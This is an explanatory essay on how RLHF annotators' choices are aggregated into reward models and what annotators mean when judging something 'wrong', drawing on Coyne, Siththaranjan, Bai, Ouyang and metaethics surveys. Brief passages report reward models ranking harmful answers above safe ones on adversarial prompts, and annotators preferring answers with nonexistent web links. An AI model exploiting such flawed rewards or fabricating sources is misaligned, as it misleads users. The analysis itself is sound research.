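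The last step of training can turn a modest majority into near unanimity. If annotators chose answer A over answer B 60% of the time, the odds of A were 1.5 to 1. If the language model starts out equally likely to give either answer, and training fully achieves its aim, its odds of giving A become 1.5 raised to the power 1/*β*, where *β* is the strength of the penalty for drifting from the starting model. With *β* = 1, the chatbot gives A 60% of the time, matching the annotators. With *β* = 0.1, the odds are 1.5¹⁰, or about 58 to 1, and it gives A about 98% of the time. Delphi had a similar effect when it printed only its most probable verdict.

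Researchers at the AI company Anthropic said that the scores predict choices. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) compared their reward models' predictions with choices the models had not seen in training. The predictions about helpfulness were very well calibrated, which means that when the scores implied a 70% chance that people would prefer an answer, people preferred it about 70% of the time. But people can prefer a bad answer, and the workers often chose answers with links to web pages that didn't exist, although the researchers had told them that lying isn't helpful.

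### Combining annotators who disagree

The Bradley–Terry model assumes that every answer has one true score and that annotators' choices vary randomly around it. Real annotators also differ systematically. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, use the term "hidden context" for anything that affects a choice but isn't available to the reward model, such as who the annotator is or which question the company asked. They prove that a reward model trained in the standard way combines annotators' choices using a voting rule called the Borda count. An answer's Borda count is the average probability that a randomly chosen annotator prefers it to another answer. The answer with the highest Borda count gets the highest score if the data are unlimited, all pairs appear equally often, and the reward model is flexible enough to learn any scores.

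Suppose 100 annotators compare three answers to Ana: one reassures her, one takes no side, and one scolds her. Sixty annotators rank the reassuring answer first, the neutral one second and the scolding one last. The other 40 rank the neutral answer first, the scolding one second and the reassuring one last.

| Answer | Preferred to reassuring | Preferred to neutral | Preferred to scolding | Borda count |
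|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reassuring | – | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Neutral | 40% | – | 100% | 70% |
| Scolding | 40% | 0% | – | 20% |

The neutral answer gets the highest score, though most annotators prefer the reassuring one. The fitted scores imply that about 58% of annotators would choose the neutral answer over the reassuring one, when only 40% do. The neutral answer wins because every annotator prefers it to the scolding one. If the company had left out the scolding answer, the reassuring answer would have won by 60 to 40, even with the annotators' opinions about Ana unchanged. A chatbot's even-handedness may therefore result from which bad answers its developers happened to include in the comparisons.

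The 60 could also get their way by falsely claiming to prefer scolding to neutrality. The neutral answer's Borda count would then fall to 40%, and the reassuring answer would win. Voting theorists have long known that the Borda count gives people an incentive to misreport their preferences, as Siththaranjan and colleagues point out. A contractor paid by the hour has little reason to do so, but a campaigner might if she knew that her answers would shape a popular chatbot.

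The scores also leave out how much an answer matters to people. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that advises American students on applying to college. Most of its users are well off and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, which is aid for low-income students, so the chatbot learns to mention it less. Suppose 80 of 100 students each lose one unit of benefit from reading about the grant, while the other 20 each gain 20 units. The average gain is (400 − 80)/100 = 3.2 units, but 80% of students choose the answer that omits the grant, so that answer scores about 1.39 higher.

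If the low-income students gained only two units each, the average effect would be a loss of 0.4 units, yet all 100 students would still make the same choices. Nobody can therefore tell from these choices which answer is better on average. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method of learning from comparisons alone can always recover the average benefit. They also warn that simply giving more weight to people with extreme preferences could be dangerous. When people's departures from the average follow the same pattern for every answer, the scores do rank answers by average benefit.

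Preference comparisons summarize people's attitudes differently from an average of how strongly they feel. A company can ask about strength but may not use the replies. Bai and colleagues let workers show how strongly they preferred an answer, but discarded the weakest preferences and counted all the others equally.

### Three jobs for an annotator

Whether any of this is a fault depends on what the annotators are supposed to contribute. Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, distinguishes three roles that developers may give annotators, often without saying so. Annotators may extend the designers' judgment by applying it to cases the designers have no time to consider. They may provide evidence, which gives the designers reason to believe something. Or they may have authority, which gives the designers reason to do what the annotators say even if the designers think it is mistaken.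 The same roles arise in newer methods that train a language model directly on the comparisons, without a separate reward model.

Coyne argues that each role calls for a different way of running the project. Evidence has two rows here because annotators can give evidence about a fact or about a community's views.

| Role | Whom to choose | A suitable question | How to check answers | How to combine answers |
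|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extension | People who judge as the designers would | "Which best fits company policy?" | Compare them with the designers' answers or with one another | A single label is usually enough |
| Evidence about facts | People with relevant knowledge | "Given what you know, do you think that this model output is true?" | Compare annotators with one another | A single label is usually enough |
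| Evidence about a community's views | A representative sample, or people who know the community well | "Do you think that most people would find this offensive?" | Neither comparison is suitable | Keep the proportions |
| Authority | A random or representative sample | "Do you think the system should not be able to produce this output?" | Neither comparison is suitable | Needs a moral argument; majority rule is the usual starting point |

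An annotator whose job is to apply a company's policy is doing it badly if she keeps disagreeing with the designers, and the company can replace her. But replacing her would distort the result if the annotators represent a community.

These roles don't correspond exactly to norms, sentiment and correctness. Evidence about facts fits correctness if there are moral facts, and it then depends on the sign principle, that people's disapproval is a reliable sign of wrongness. Evidence about a community's views could concern either norms or sentiments. Coyne allows designers to gather it by asking people who are good at detecting what the community thinks or by sampling its members, and treats these as two ways of finding out the same thing. In Ana's village before the preacher came, the two methods would have given opposite results, because 90 people thought that most of their neighbours disapproved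 but only 30 disapproved themselves. A developer who wants "community standards" has to decide whether to ask people what they think themselves or what they believe their neighbours think.

Extension doesn't match any of the three senses, since an annotator who asks herself what the designers would say is reporting neither her own attitude nor her community's norm. But the designers may want the chatbot to follow one of those three, and Coyne makes an exception for such cases. If they want it to track what is really harmful, they should choose annotators who are good at recognising harm rather than at guessing what the designers think.

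An exercise of authority is a decision, so it doesn't describe anything. It would settle what a chatbot tells people like Ana, just as the village assembly's vote settles who may use the hall, but it wouldn't settle whether those people did wrong.

It is less obvious how paid annotators could acquire authority. Coyne agrees that a lone annotator has none, but suggests that a group could have some if its members are a random or representative sample of the public and the designers agree to be bound by them. He compares such a group to a small legislature and cites philosophers who would choose real legislators by lot. He argues that annotators could have this authority even though the designers hired them and wrote their questions, since governments also set up independent agencies and then leave them alone or even submit to their supervision.

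That answers the objection in principle, but few companies would pass the test, because a company that can quietly discard an unwelcome result hasn't delegated anything. Members of a legislature also know that they are legislating, whereas somebody who is asked which answer is more helpful may only be thinking of what would help her. She might choose differently if she knew that she was deciding how a chatbot would talk to millions of people, but she would also have more reason to vote strategically.

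### Two projects from 2022

Coyne classifies InstructGPT as a case of extension, mainly because its makers, Ouyang and colleagues, wrote that "we are aligning to our preferences". The quotation is accurate but incomplete, because they list four influences on the data. The first is the preferences of the contractors who made the choices, and the second is the researchers' own. The third is the customers whose requests supplied most of the prompts. The fourth is that these customers weren't representative, since OpenAI had picked them from a waiting list that began with its own employees. Ouyang and colleagues don't claim that any of these groups is the right source of preferences.

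The researchers' selection of contractors supports Coyne's reading more strongly. Candidates flagged sensitive text and ranked answers, and the researchers compared the results with their own, looking for about 75% agreement. They also wrote the instructions and settled doubtful cases in a shared chat room. However, they chose contractors partly for their self-reported ability to recognise sensitive speech about different groups, which suggests that the researchers wanted knowledge they lacked. They also hired some contractors without screening, to see whether people who had produced no training data would like InstructGPT's answers. These contractors preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 about as often as the others did, and agreed with one another 77% of the time, compared with 73% for the screened group. So screening can't explain all of the agreement. Shared instructions might explain much of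 it, as might some answers being plainly better.

The instructions for the final evaluation mix several kinds of question. They define "harmless" as not causing physical, psychological or social harm to people, or damage to property, the environment or important institutions. The examples include treating people with kindness and not giving bad advice, so an annotator still needs her own idea of what is kind and which advice is bad. She must also work out what the user intended and, in borderline cases, ask herself which answer she would rather receive from an assistant who was trying to help her. An annotator who follows the instructions carefully could therefore judge one answer by OpenAI's definition, the next by what she guesses the user wanted, and a third by what she would want herself. Coyne calls this fragmentation and suggests that it may partly explain why annotators often disagree.

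Bai and colleagues at Anthropic wrote that they didn't aim to define "helpful" and "harmless", and mostly let workers interpret these words "as they see fit". In one task, workers asked a chatbot for help with anything they liked and chose the more helpful and honest of two answers at each turn. In another, workers tried to provoke the chatbot into bad behaviour, such as helping to plan a bank robbery, and chose the more harmful answer. The researchers picked workers for the quality and variety of their conversations, without testing whether the workers agreed with them.

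Coyne classifies this project as a case of evidence, and he is clearly right that it isn't extension. He notes that the researchers hoped to benefit from the "wisdom of the crowd", and he sees the preference for good writers as a way of choosing people who think well about complex questions. But the researchers mentioned the crowd's wisdom while explaining why they collected varied data cheaply instead of checking a smaller set carefully, and they never said what they expected the crowd to be wise about.

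Later in the same paper, Bai and colleagues say that they let the workers' common sense "define" helpful and harmless behaviour. If harmful behaviour is by definition whatever the workers call harmful, their choices can't be misleading about it, as evidence of a separate fact could be. The researchers also didn't treat the workers as people who might know better than they did. When they compared the workers' choices with their own, the two matched only about 63% of the time, where chance would give 50%. They called this agreement poor, but they used the data without trying to find out who was mistaken. At one stage, about 20 workers were producing some 80% of the data.

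The evidence label fits the helpfulness task better than the harmlessness task. Workers who wrote their own requests could judge well which answer helped them, although they couldn't always tell whether it was true. In the harmlessness task, they posed as troublemakers and judged harm to other people, and nothing suggests they were especially good at judging it. Even in the helpfulness task, their choices were evidence of their own satisfaction, which is closer to sentiment than to correctness.

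A simpler explanation of the project is that Bai and colleagues wanted to find out whether the training method worked, and almost any consistent set of preferences would do for that. They say they avoided the question of how AI systems in public use should behave. The workers' choices served as a placeholder for an answer that nobody had yet given, which isn't one of Coyne's three roles. This becomes a problem if somebody later trains a public chatbot on the same choices and treats them as a considered view of what is harmful.

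One of Coyne's criticisms of this project seems misplaced. He says the researchers diluted the workers' independent judgment by discussing hard cases with them in an online channel. Bai and colleagues say they used the channel to make sure pay was fair and to hear about problems. It was the InstructGPT team that used a chat room for difficult cases.

### Asking for an opinion or for a rule

Some of the confusion in these projects was avoidable. In *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks*, Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2021) had already urged people who build language datasets to choose between two approaches. Descriptive annotation encourages annotators to give their own views, so the dataset works like a detailed survey. Prescriptive annotation asks them to set their views aside and apply one belief set out in the dataset's guidelines. A dataset built without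 deliberately choosing between them is hard to use, because its labels neither show the range of people's beliefs nor reflect one belief consistently.

To show the difference, Röttger and colleagues had 60 people label the same 200 Twitter posts as hateful or not. They randomly assigned 20 people to each of three sets of instructions.

| Question | Further guidance | Average agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
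| "Do you personally feel this post is hateful?" | None | 73.9% | 0.20 |
| "Does this post meet the criteria for hate speech?" | Detailed guidelines | 93.7% | 0.78 |
| "Does this post meet the criteria for hate speech?" | A short definition | 72.5% | 0.15 |

Kappa measures how far agreement exceeds what chance would produce:

*κ* = (observed agreement − chance agreement)/(1 − chance agreement).

Kappa is 0 if people agree only as often as chance predicts and 1 if they always agree. The group that gave personal views agreed on nearly three quarters of the labels, but its kappa was only 0.20. One label was so much more common than the other that people labelling posts at random in the same proportions would have agreed about 67% of the time.

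The group with the short definition is the most relevant to RLHF. Its members were asked an official-sounding question, but they agreed with one another no more than the people who gave personal opinions did, and disagreement within each group tended to occur on the same posts. Röttger and colleagues conclude that people without detailed guidelines fall back on their own views. The experiment was small and covered only hate speech, but it gives developers a reason to doubt that a brief definition of "harmless" will make annotators apply a company's standard.

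Detailed guidelines made people consistent, but not necessarily correct. If the guidelines had defined every mention of a religion as hateful, 20 careful annotators would have agreed just as well. Written guidelines have the advantage that outsiders can read them and object, but annotators still have to use their own judgment in the cases they don't cover.

The term "prescriptive" can be misleading here, because a label marking a post as a violation of the guidelines is a descriptive claim. Someone who thinks the guidelines are foolish can still accept it. The people who wrote the guidelines made the normative decision when they chose which belief to encode.

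Prescriptive annotation corresponds closely to Coyne's extension. Descriptive annotation corresponds to evidence about a community's views, but only if the annotators represent that community. Röttger and colleagues estimate that this takes dozens or even hundreds of people for each item, whereas most InstructGPT comparisons came from one contractor each. Neither approach covers annotators who decide what the system should do. Röttger and colleagues also leave out evidence about moral facts, because they think questions such as what counts as hateful have no single objectively true answer.

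### Separate scores and how to weigh them

Coyne recommends splitting annotation into separate questions and choosing the most suitable role for annotators in each. Annotators who judge whether a chatbot gave the right dose of a medicine should provide evidence about a fact. For offensive words in popular songs, they should provide evidence about the community's views. A company may decide for itself whether its chatbot sounds excited or neutral, so annotators can extend the company's judgment on that question. But whether a chatbot should take sides in a political controversy affects everybody, and he thinks representative annotators should have authority on such questions.

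This would be an improvement because it would stop a company from treating a mistake about medicine and a dislike of exclamation marks as the same kind of disagreement. The practical objection is that "helpful" alone can be split into correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity, and each extra question requires more annotators and more computing.

It is also hard to choose a role for annotators on the questions that people disagree about most. Coyne says the choice depends mainly on what kind of standard the question has, which he acknowledges is effectively a metaethical matter. A realist would want annotators to provide evidence about whether Ana did wrong, while a simple relativist would want evidence about what her village thinks. Someone who believes that no standard settles the question would give annotators authority or let the company decide. So a company can't assign a role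 without taking a position on what "wrong" means.

It can partly avoid this by asking a different question. People might vote on what a chatbot should tell Ana, even if there is a fact about whether she did wrong. Coyne treats the 2020 US presidential election this way. There is a fact about who won, but he thinks the public should decide whether a chatbot states it or declines to answer. The drawback is that the public might vote to withhold a plain fact.

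Suppose a company solves these problems and trains one reward model for helpfulness and another for harmlessness. It still has to combine their scores, perhaps by the rule

total = *w* × helpfulness + (1 − *w*) × harmlessness,

where *w* is a weight between 0 and 1. If answer A is 1.5 points ahead of answer B on helpfulness and 2 points behind on harmlessness, A has the higher total only when 1.5*w* is greater than 2(1 − *w*), which means that *w* must be more than about 0.57. The company will train its chatbot towards A if it sets *w* at 0.6 and towards B if it sets *w* at 0.5. The annotators who compared the answers on each quality didn't say which weight is right.

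Adding the scores together doesn't weigh a benefit against a harm, because the scores measure how widely annotators agree. A lead of 2 points on harmlessness means only that about 88% of annotators would call response B less harmful than response A. They may agree so widely because A contains a mild insult that is hard to miss. If A instead contained a dangerous mistake about preserving meat, and only 60% of annotators noticed it, B's lead would shrink to 0.41.

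Developers who train a single reward model also choose weights, though not always on purpose. Ouyang and colleagues told their contractors to put helpfulness first when labelling training data, but truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluation, because those were what the researchers really cared about. Bai and colleagues based most of their reported results on about 96,000 comparisons on helpfulness and 44,000 on harmlessness. Their reward model was more accurate, averaged across the two kinds of comparison, when they counted errors about harmlessness two or three times as heavily. That is a good reason to use those weights for predicting choices, but it doesn't show that harmlessness is two or three times as important as helpfulness.

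Siththaranjan and colleagues tested reward models trained on the public version of these data. They collected prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer, and checked how often each model scored the harmful answer above a safe one. A model trained only on helpfulness did so 52.4% of the time, and one trained only on harmlessness 3.7%. A model trained on both did so 25.1% of the time, because the training data didn't indicate whether each choice was about helpfulness or harmlessness.

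Their remedy is a reward model that estimates a range of possible scores for each answer. A wide range indicates that people disagreed or were answering different questions, and training can then penalise answers with wide ranges. With one version of this method, the rate fell to 13.4%, while accuracy on ordinary helpfulness choices was 66.2%, compared with 68.2% for the standard model. This is a useful safeguard, but someone has to decide how heavily to penalise disagreement. The range also doesn't show why people disagreed, so in a society divided over slavery, the method would penalise an answer that condemned it.

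Coyne leaves the question of weights open. He points out that a single reward score already contains a hidden weighting, so the problem isn't unique to his proposal. He adds that his three roles apply to the weights too, so the designers could set them, look for evidence about the right ones, or let representatives of the public decide. That clarifies the options, but someone must still choose among them, and the question of who should decide arises again for that choice. Political constitutions stop a similar regress by specifying who decides what, and people accept them for reasons other than an earlier vote. A company that sets its own weights has no comparable claim to authority over the people who use its chatbot.

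### Written principles and the public

Some developers have replaced many of their annotators with a language model. In constitutional AI, a method proposed in 2022, people write a list of principles and a language model uses them to compare answers. Coyne sees this as a mixture of roles. The designers extend their own judgment by choosing the principles, but whether the model labels an answer "harmful" depends on how people used the word in its training text. That usage may reflect moral argument, community standards or both.

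A principle is easier to inspect than 100,000 separate choices, but it can have the same ambiguity. "Choose the less harmful answer" doesn't specify whether an answer that encourages Ana to ignore her village's rule is harmful because it would shock the village, or only if it would hurt someone. A researcher can ask annotators how they interpreted the principle, but when a model makes the comparisons, no annotator has expressed a sentiment about the answers.

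In a later variant, collective constitutional AI, a representative group from outside the company chooses the principles. The model's comparisons then extend that group's judgment instead of the designers'. This gives the public a more plausible claim to authority than ordinary annotation, because the participants know they are choosing rules. The participants still depend on the company to adopt their rules and on the model to apply them as intended.

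Bai and colleagues argued in 2022 that researchers alone shouldn't decide how AI systems should behave. They suggested that an independent organisation with ethical, legal and cultural expertise could produce a shared set of preference comparisons, with a wider range of people having a say in how it did so. The expertise would be a reason to trust the organisation's judgments as evidence, and the wider participation would be a reason to accept its decisions as authoritative. Coyne thinks that evidence and authority can be combined, as they are in a jury. People have reason to accept a jury's verdict both because it tends to be right and because its members were chosen at random. But he warns that the two can conflict when a representative who is trying to find the truth disagrees with the people she represents.

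He also warns about companies that claim to defer to annotators but keep control. Suppose a company removes the panellists who disagree with its staff, then announces that a representative panel decided what its chatbot says about marriage. If the chatbot's advice later hurts someone, the company can blame the public for a decision that was its own.

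## How to find out which question respondents answered

A company needs to know which question its annotators answered, whatever role it gives them. Suppose that in Ana's village, before the preacher came, half of the 100 adults had answered "Is it wrong?" with the community's view and half with their own. Then 45 people in the first half and 15 in the second would have said "wrong". With 60 answers, "wrong" would have been the majority label, although 70 villagers didn't themselves disapprove.

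### Working backwards from the total

The readings don't have to be evenly split for this to happen. Let *a* be the share of people who would say yes if asked about the community, *b* the share who would say yes if asked about their own view, and *q* the share who take "Is it wrong?" as a question about the community. If opinions are the same among people who read it either way, the share who answer "wrong" is

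*T* = *qa* + (1 − *q*)*b*.

In the village, *a* is 0.9 and *b* is 0.3, so *T* = 0.3 + 0.6*q*. The label becomes "wrong" once more than a third of the villagers have the community in mind.

The pollster can't work out *q* from *T* alone. But she could divide her respondents into three random groups, and ask one group about their neighbours' disapproval, another about their own, and the last simply whether it is wrong. She would then have estimates of *a*, *b* and *T*, and could calculate

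*q* = (*T* − *b*)/(*a* − *b*).

A dataset's makers could run the same test by asking new annotators about a sample of its items, wording the question in each of these ways.

The test is useful only for items on which the community's view and people's own views differ. If the pollster asked 100 people in each group, drawn from a large population with the village's opinions, her estimate of *q* would have a margin of error of about 0.18. If *a* were 0.55 and *b* 0.45, the margin would be larger than 1, and the estimate would be worthless. Bank robbery is a bad test item because nearly everyone condemns it and expects others to do the same.

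The formula can also give the wrong result when people's opinions affect how they read the question. Suppose the 30 villagers who disapprove all answer for themselves, and another 30, who don't disapprove, answer "wrong" because they think their neighbours disapprove. The number answering "wrong" is again 60, so the formula again gives one half, though only 30 people answered for the community.

A more serious problem is that some villagers may take the question literally, setting aside both custom and their own feelings to consider whether the marriage wrongs anyone. The pollster doesn't know how many villagers do this or what they conclude. Perhaps all 100 did this and 60 decided that the marriage was wrong, in which case nobody read the question in either of the ways the formula assumes. She could add a fourth wording, such as "Is it really wrong, whatever anyone thinks?", but people may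 read that in different ways too.

### When two questions should have the same answer

Wording can matter even when two questions should produce the same result. In *Judging facts, judging norms*, Balagopalan, Madras and colleagues (2023) invented four rules: a dress code for an office or school, a policy on school meals, a code for dogs in an apartment building, and guidelines for comments in an online forum. Each rule prohibited three features, such as high sugar content in a meal. They collected 2,000 photographs or comments for each rule.

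One group of online workers said whether each of the three features was present, without seeing the rule. The researchers counted an item as a violation if a worker saw at least one feature. A different group read the rule and said whether each item broke it. Twenty people in each group judged each item.

Since the rule prohibited exactly those three features, both methods should have produced the same results. But the share of workers whose answers amounted to "violation" differed, in either direction, by an average of about 10 percentage points for clothes and comments and about 20 for meals and dogs. Workers asked directly usually found fewer violations. When differences in opposite directions cancel, the average gap is less than 8 points for clothes and comments and between 15 and 20 for meals and dogs.

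Careless answers might explain part of the gap. A worker who wrongly reports each absent feature 5% of the time will report at least one of the three about 14% of the time, and the researchers' method would count this as a violation. But workers who had read the rule also reported 11 of the 12 individual features less often, which carelessness alone can't easily explain. The gap was not due to missing context either. In another version, Balagopalan and colleagues told workers what the judgment was for, such as whether the clothes could be worn in an office or school, but didn't give them the rule. These workers' answers still differed from those of people who judged violations directly.

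If a dataset's makers ask annotators only whether Ana married without consent, they can't safely record that the annotators think she broke the village's rule. A villager who knows that Ana's mother merely shrugged might say that Ana neither married without consent nor broke the rule.

But the experiment doesn't separate norms, sentiment and correctness. Balagopalan and colleagues call the direct judgments "normative", but someone can agree that a dog breaks the building's code and still think the code is silly. The researchers set the rules, so respondents didn't have to decide which community's rules counted or whether those rules were good. The results show that wording matters, but they don't show which question people have in mind when they read the word "wrong".

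### Asking people what makes an act wrong

Another approach is to ask people what they take moral claims to be about. In *The psychology of meta-ethics*, Goodwin and Darley (2008) first asked 50 Princeton students to rate their agreement with 26 statements and to mark each as true, false, or "an opinion or attitude". The statements covered ethics, social conventions, taste and facts. Most students (61%) marked as true the statement that robbing a bank to pay for an expensive holiday is morally bad. Only 2% marked as true a statement that abortion is permissible, and 92% called it an opinion, although on average the students leaned towards agreeing with it.

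Goodwin and Darley then told the students that somebody else had disagreed with them on issues they had strong views on. The students said whether the other person was surely mistaken, neither of them might be mistaken, or they might be mistaken themselves. The researchers combined the answers from both stages into a scale from 1 to 3. A response scored 3 if the student treated the statement as true or false and thought that one side must be mistaken. The average was 2.91 for facts, 2.56 for ethics, 2.00 for conventions and 1.34 for taste. In a second experiment, instead of choosing between "true" and "opinion", 76 people said whether there could be a correct answer. On ethical statements, 70% of the responses got the top score, compared with 50% in the first experiment.

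These results don't clearly show that people usually answer moral questions as questions about objective facts. *Empirical research on folk moral objectivism*, a review of this research, points out that almost half of the answers to one question chose the option that the researchers themselves regarded as subjectivist. The high scores also come only from statements that participants strongly accepted or rejected.

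Calling a statement true doesn't show which question a person answered, because its truth may still depend on what people think. The students called 55% of the statements about conventions true, compared with 37% of those about ethics. 86% of them called a statement about driving on the left true, although which side people should drive on depends entirely on law and custom. Similarly, if Marta takes "Is it wrong?" as a question about her village's rules, she will call it true that marrying without consent is wrong, and will think that a neighbour who denies it is mistaken.

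Pölzler and Wright (2019), in *Anti-Realist Pluralism*, tried to correct this by giving participants answers that distinguished the objective, cultural, individual and expressive views. They first explained how making a moral judgment differs from making a claim about the nature of morality, and tested whether participants had understood. Participants then chose among descriptions of moral facts in several tasks, including one where they chose a theory and another where they said what morality is most like.

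| What moral claims depend on or express | Chose the theory | Chose the comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Facts independent of what anyone thinks | 20% | 10% (science or mathematics) |
| God's will | 12% | 11% (religion) |
| What most people in a culture think | 27% | 46% (social conventions) |
| What the individual thinks | 7% | 28% (personal taste) |
| Facts that don't exist, so moral claims are never true | 4% | 3% (superstition) |
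| Only the speaker's feelings or attitudes | 30% | 3% (exclamations) |

Few people chose objective facts in either task. The expressive answer was the most popular when people chose a theory, but almost nobody chose it when they picked a comparison. In a third task, about two people who disagree, the individual answer was the most popular, at 47%. The same 117 people did all three tasks, so a researcher could reach very different conclusions about what they meant by "wrong" depending on which task she used.

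Pölzler and Wright conclude that many people think moral truth depends on both their own beliefs and their culture's. Answers also varied by issue. On adultery, 43% of answers tied moral truth to the culture and 34% to the individual. On abortion, the figures were 24% and 59%. If people's reading of a question also varies by issue, a pollster can't estimate *q* from a few items and apply it to the whole dataset.

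Bush and Moss (2020), in *Misunderstanding Metaethics*, doubt that any of these measures are reliable, because they think most participants don't interpret the questions as researchers intend. For example, someone who says that neither side in a dispute need be mistaken may only mean that she can't tell who is right. Some of Pölzler and Wright's results support this worry. After reading the explanation, only 35% of their students classified all 14 practice sentences correctly on the first attempt, though 69% of their online participants did. Pölzler and Wright excluded 55 of their 172 participants, often for poor comprehension or rushed answers. Excluding them probably made the results more reliable, but less typical of annotators who spend a few seconds on each item.

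The answer options may also have affected the results. Four of the six denied that there are objective moral facts, so someone answering at random would have denied them two thirds of the time. Pölzler and Wright acknowledge this imbalance. They reply that, in a separate study, people who did the same disagreement tasks mostly treated scientific claims as objective, but not conventions or personal preferences.

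Researchers also disagree about how to set up the disputes. Sarkissian and colleagues found that people tended to call both sides correct when one side came from a radically different culture or species. Sousa, Allard and colleagues (2021), in *Folk Moral Objectivism*, think this result is misleading because participants may have made unintended assumptions about the exotic party, such as that an alien didn't know that stabbing hurts. Sousa and colleagues hold that when people see a harmful action as unjust, they think only the side condemning it is correct. This could be true even if most people treat abortion as a matter of opinion. The literature is also easy to misread, since Moss and colleagues (2025) list five pairs of terms, such as "objectivism and relativism" and "realism and antirealism", that researchers have used for the same positions.

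Even a perfect measure of what people think makes a moral claim correct would not show how they reached a particular answer. Josef may believe in objective moral facts and rely on his gut feeling because he trusts it to detect them. A villager who thinks right and wrong depend on her culture may also rely on her gut feeling, because she assumes others in her culture share it.

It might be better to ask about the act itself: "Suppose everyone in the village came to approve of marrying without consent. Would it still be wrong?" People who had only been reporting the village's opinion should say no. But people who say yes don't necessarily believe in objective moral facts. Blackburn, an expressivist, would still condemn kicking dogs if everyone approved of it, and so would someone who just hates to see dogs hurt.

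### Asking for reasons

People can usually say why they think an act is wrong, even if they have no theory of wrongness. Machidon, Centa Strahovnik and colleagues had three annotators judge each of 500 items selected from ETHICS (*Agreement Is Not Alignment*, 2026). The annotators gave the same verdict 88% of the time. When they judged an act in the commonsense part to be wrong, they also chose their reasons from ten principles, including harm, honesty, promise-keeping and respect.

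The annotators agreed much less about the grounds for their verdicts. The measure of agreement was the number of principles both annotators chose, divided by the number that at least one of them chose. If one picks harm and respect and the other picks harm and honesty, the overlap is one third. The average was 0.42 for commonsense items and only 0.27 for items about whether an excuse releases someone from a duty. These figures aren't directly comparable with the 88%, because people are more likely to match by chance when choosing between two verdicts than when choosing any combination of ten principles. Still, they show that people who choose the same label often have different considerations in mind.

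Machidon and colleagues mainly wanted to know whether language models share people's reasons. In one item, someone says he doesn't have to pay cash at a toll booth because he stole the car. The annotators and the models all rejected the excuse. Two of the three annotators marked it irrelevant to the toll, but every model marked it morally wrong, apparently because of the theft. Comparing only the labels, without the reasons, would have missed this difference.

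But these reasons can't show whether an annotator was reporting a norm, a sentiment or a belief about correctness. None of the ten principles is "people here disapprove" or "it makes me uncomfortable", and the instructions told annotators to focus on ethics rather than on law or etiquette. If Marta only wanted to report her village's rule, she would still have to choose a principle like respect. The five annotators who shared the work had broadly similar Central European backgrounds, so the reasons other people chose might overlap more or less than theirs did.

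To use reasons as a test, a dataset's makers could add those missing options or let people write their own explanations. "Nobody here does that" would suggest that Marta was reporting a norm, and "I just find it cold" would suggest a sentiment. "It humiliates her parents" would be harder to classify. A realist could offer it as evidence that the marriage was wrong, but it could equally explain why Marta disapproves or why the village has the rule. People also sometimes think of a reason only when asked for one.

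Annotators can say what kind of standard they are applying, at least in simple cases. Liga, Yu and Magnini (2026), in *Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models*, needed test phrases that were clearly moral or clearly not. Five annotators compared 242 pairs of phrases, such as comforting or mocking a crying child, and greeting or avoiding the host of a party. They said which version was better and whether the comparison involved judging anyone's action, choice or work. If it did, they gave separate ratings from 0 to 3 for how much the difference was a matter of morality, self-interest, etiquette, beauty and good evidence.

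The researchers kept 227 pairs on which at least four of the five annotators saw the intended kind of difference. The moral pairs got an average moral rating of 2.8, while pairs that involved another standard got 0.2. The annotators agreed more on whether a difference was moral than on how serious it was. Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance agreement, was 0.98 for which version was better, 0.74 for the kind of standard, and 0.34 for how much worse the worse version was.

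A dataset's makers could use these scales to find items like Delphi's warning about soy milk, where "wrong" means "bad for you". Separate ratings also let an annotator mark a rude remark as both impolite and hurtful instead of having to choose. But Liga and colleagues wrote most of the pairs to differ by a single standard and dropped those that didn't, so annotators would probably agree less on ordinary items. They also defined the moral standard by effects on other people, which leaves no obvious place for a religious duty that affects only the believer.

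They also did not ask respondents whose standard it was. Marta might give marrying without consent a 3 for morality because the village treats it as a moral matter, while Josef might give it a 3 because he sees it that way himself. To tell these answers apart, a researcher would also have to ask whether respondents accept the standard themselves.

### Telling people what others think

If respondents are describing other people's opinions, learning those opinions should change their answers. Chen, Shin and colleagues (2026), in *Controversy and Group Certainty Jointly Shape Everyday Moral Judgments*, recruited 2,159 adults online and gave each two real disputes from the same Reddit forum as Scruples. Participants said whether the person who posted the story was at fault and rated their confidence. Some then saw what percentage of the forum's commenters agreed with them, others saw how certain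 each side seemed, and others saw both. A control group picked a topic for the story instead. Everyone then judged the dispute again, without having seen any arguments.

In the control group, 5.3% of judgments weakened, meaning that people changed their verdict or became less confident. When people saw the split in opinion, 15.9% of judgments weakened. The figure was 27.3% when people learned that they were in the minority and 7.9% when they learned that they were in the majority. Seeing the split also made some people more confident. Of the judgments that started below full confidence, 25.9% strengthened, compared with 8.6% in the control group.

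The people whose judgments weakened could have been answering any of three questions. They may have taken the question to be about what most people think, in which case they had just learned the answer. They may have been reporting their own feelings and changed their answers to fit in. Or they may have been trying to work out who was really at fault and treated the majority as evidence, as the sign principle recommends. Participants' comments don't show which explanation is right. One wrote that the nearly even split "leaves me a little uncertain either way", which fits more than one of them. Chen and colleagues say that they couldn't identify the mechanism, and that their results don't show whether the revised judgments were any better.

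The judgments that did not weaken are more informative. They made up almost three quarters of those that turned out to be in the minority. If the participants who made them believed the figures, they can't have been trying to say what most of the forum thought. But they could still have been reporting the norms of their own communities, since few people regard a Reddit forum as their community.

A better test would use figures from more than one place. Suppose the pollster tells one random group of villagers that 70 of their village's 100 adults don't disapprove of marrying without consent. She tells another group the same about a distant village that theirs has had no contact with. A villager reporting her own village's opinion has reason to respond only to the local figure. A villager looking for the correct answer has at least as much reason to respond to the distant figure, because its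 residents formed their opinions independently. A villager reporting her own disapproval has no reason to respond to either figure.

If half of the villagers had taken "Is it wrong?" as a question about what most of their neighbours think, and everyone believed the local figure, the 45 people in that half who had said "wrong" would change their answer. The number of villagers saying "wrong" would fall from 60 to 15. If everyone had answered for themselves, the number would stay at 30. These results would be easy to tell apart, but people who change their answers just to agree with their neighbours could produce a similar fall. If the distant figure has a large effect too, people are probably not just reporting local opinion.

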